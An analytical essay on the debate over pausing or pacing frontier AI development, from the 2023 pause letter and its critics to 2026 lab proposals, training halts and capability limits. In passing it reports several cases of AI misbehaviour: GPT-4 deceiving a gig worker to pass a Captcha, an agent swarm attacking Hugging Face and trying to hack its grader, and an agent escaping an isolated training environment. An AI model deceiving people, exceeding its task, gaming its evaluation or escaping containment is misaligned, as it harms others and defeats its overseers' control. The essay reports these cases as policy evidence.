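Andrew Ng, who wanted governments to regulate applications of AI instead of the technology itself, attacked the proposal in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. He wrote that ChatGPT was already useful to hundreds of millions of people and that a pause would slow valuable innovations. He also thought a six-month pause would do little good because he expected human-level AI to take decades.

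These two complaints weaken each other, since a pause too short to improve safety is probably also too short to slow innovation much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveyed the reactions on his blog, thezvi, expected very little delay. Labs could keep collecting data, fine-tuning their models and building products, and a model trained six months later would benefit from almost six months of better methods. He accepted that the pause would therefore not remove much danger either, and valued it almost entirely as practice in cooperating, which labs might need to do later.

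Ng also called a pause unworkable without government intervention, which he thought would be even worse for competition and innovation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called containment neither feasible nor useful for AI, and Tyler Cowen warned that temporary government programmes often become permanent. The Future of Life Institute replied that very few developers could train such models. It suggested pausing training runs above a certain amount of computing, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organisations could train beyond GPT-4 within six months. He added that training was the easiest stage to control because it needs so much specialised equipment.

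The letter called for a verifiable pause but didn't specify who would check that the labs complied or what penalty they would face if they didn't. Mowshowitz told Cowen that the pause was not a government programme. This was true of the initial request, but it ignored the government moratorium that the signatories wanted if the labs refused. Elsewhere in the survey, he admitted that lasting government enforcement would have very serious downsides.

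Cowen also worried about losing to China, and other critics feared that OpenAI would lose its lead to less careful companies. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Mowshowitz agreed but thought that during a longer pause, chips would keep improving and piling up, so the first lab to resume could make a sudden and more dangerous jump. The institute's answer therefore works only for a short pause, although the letter asked for "at least" six months.

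Labs might keep racing even if they would all prefer to stop. Suppose, for example, that two labs each value a joint pause at 3 and a joint race at 2. If only one pauses, the lab that keeps training gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab does better by training, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses this kind of collective action problem. The institute believed that the labs would welcome a pause but felt pressure to compete, and that a public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure. The promise would work only if each lab could trust the others to keep it, so the objection about rivals is hard to answer without a way to verify the pause.

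Ng also called the dangers "sensationalistic and unrealistic" and thought that talk of runaway AI distracted people from bias, job losses and the concentration of power. Narayanan complained that the letter dwelt on speculative versions of problems that were already hurting people. The institute replied that people could work on both, and pointed to early warning signs. In 2022 researchers had shown that a drug-design model could generate new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a gig worker into solving a Captcha, a test meant to keep bots out. These examples were evidence that AI could be misused and could deceive people, but not that anyone was about to lose control of it. Mowshowitz himself thought the letter confused ordinary social harms with human extinction.

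Scott Aaronson, who backed SB 1047 a year later, asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz answered that six weeks was too short to achieve anything and that nobody would agree to six years. He would end the pause once robust checks showed an acceptably small risk to human existence, but he did not specify the checks. *Coordinated Pausing* makes a more precise proposal, which ties pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

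Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, made the opposite complaint, writing in Time magazine that six months was far too little. He was glad that others were signing the letter but refused to sign it himself. According to Mowshowitz, he wanted a permanent rule. Yudkowsky and Ng both thought a six-month pause would not achieve much, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

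### From pausing to pacing

No lab paused in 2023, and no government imposed a moratorium. Ng was right that the labs would not stop by themselves, though this doesn't show whether a pause would have been useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because labs would not have known what to do with the time. He argued that models were too weak to act coherently on their own, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This opinion is convenient for him, since his company would have had to pause, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

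In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposed a ban on developing such systems until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. The statement gives Aaronson a condition for resuming development, but scientists might never reach a consensus, so the ban could be permanent. The statement also does not explain how governments would enforce the ban.

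Employees of the leading labs made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow down AI that automates AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early tally of 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it progress but thought it should have asked for the option to stop.

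The signatories agreed with the critics of 2023 that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They disagreed with Ng about the danger.

Ng's case on that point is much weaker now that AI agents have acted against their developer's wishes. Amodei describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei's fear that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is still a prediction.

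OpenAI has since stopped some of its own training twice. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second halt, from September 20 to October 1, to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that this halt followed an agent's escape from a supposedly isolated training environment. OpenAI said the halt came "at a real competitive cost".

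The halts show that a leading lab can stop briefly without a government order when it has an urgent reason. They do not show that competing labs would stop together, let alone the United States and China, because OpenAI had its own problem to fix regardless of what its rivals did. Its complaint about what it lost by halting, if accurate, supports the people who said in 2023 that a lab would fall behind by pausing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported the same worry across the industry in July.

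Amodei's September essay tried partly to solve the problem of trust. He proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. After that, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Musk replied "Dario is right". But Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, and his company xAI builds competing models, so his support does not guarantee that he would slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

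Outside inspection is now possible, though only on the company's terms. METR, an independent evaluator, had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions mean that a rival deciding whether to keep an agreement would have to take METR's word for much of what Anthropic was doing.

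None of this gives anyone access to Chinese labs. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That is an argument for slowing down a little without China, but it would be much less convincing for a long pause, or if the lead shrank.

### The proposal for agreed limits

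OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. The limits could rise over time, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would restrict labs if somebody enforced it, but the enforcement problem that critics raised in 2023 remains.

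Altman and Brockman did suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 2.3 here. A limit would be a score that labs agreed not to go below until they had adequate safeguards.

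Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing his company's loss figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The loss score covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A lab could stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at science and coding without changing the score.
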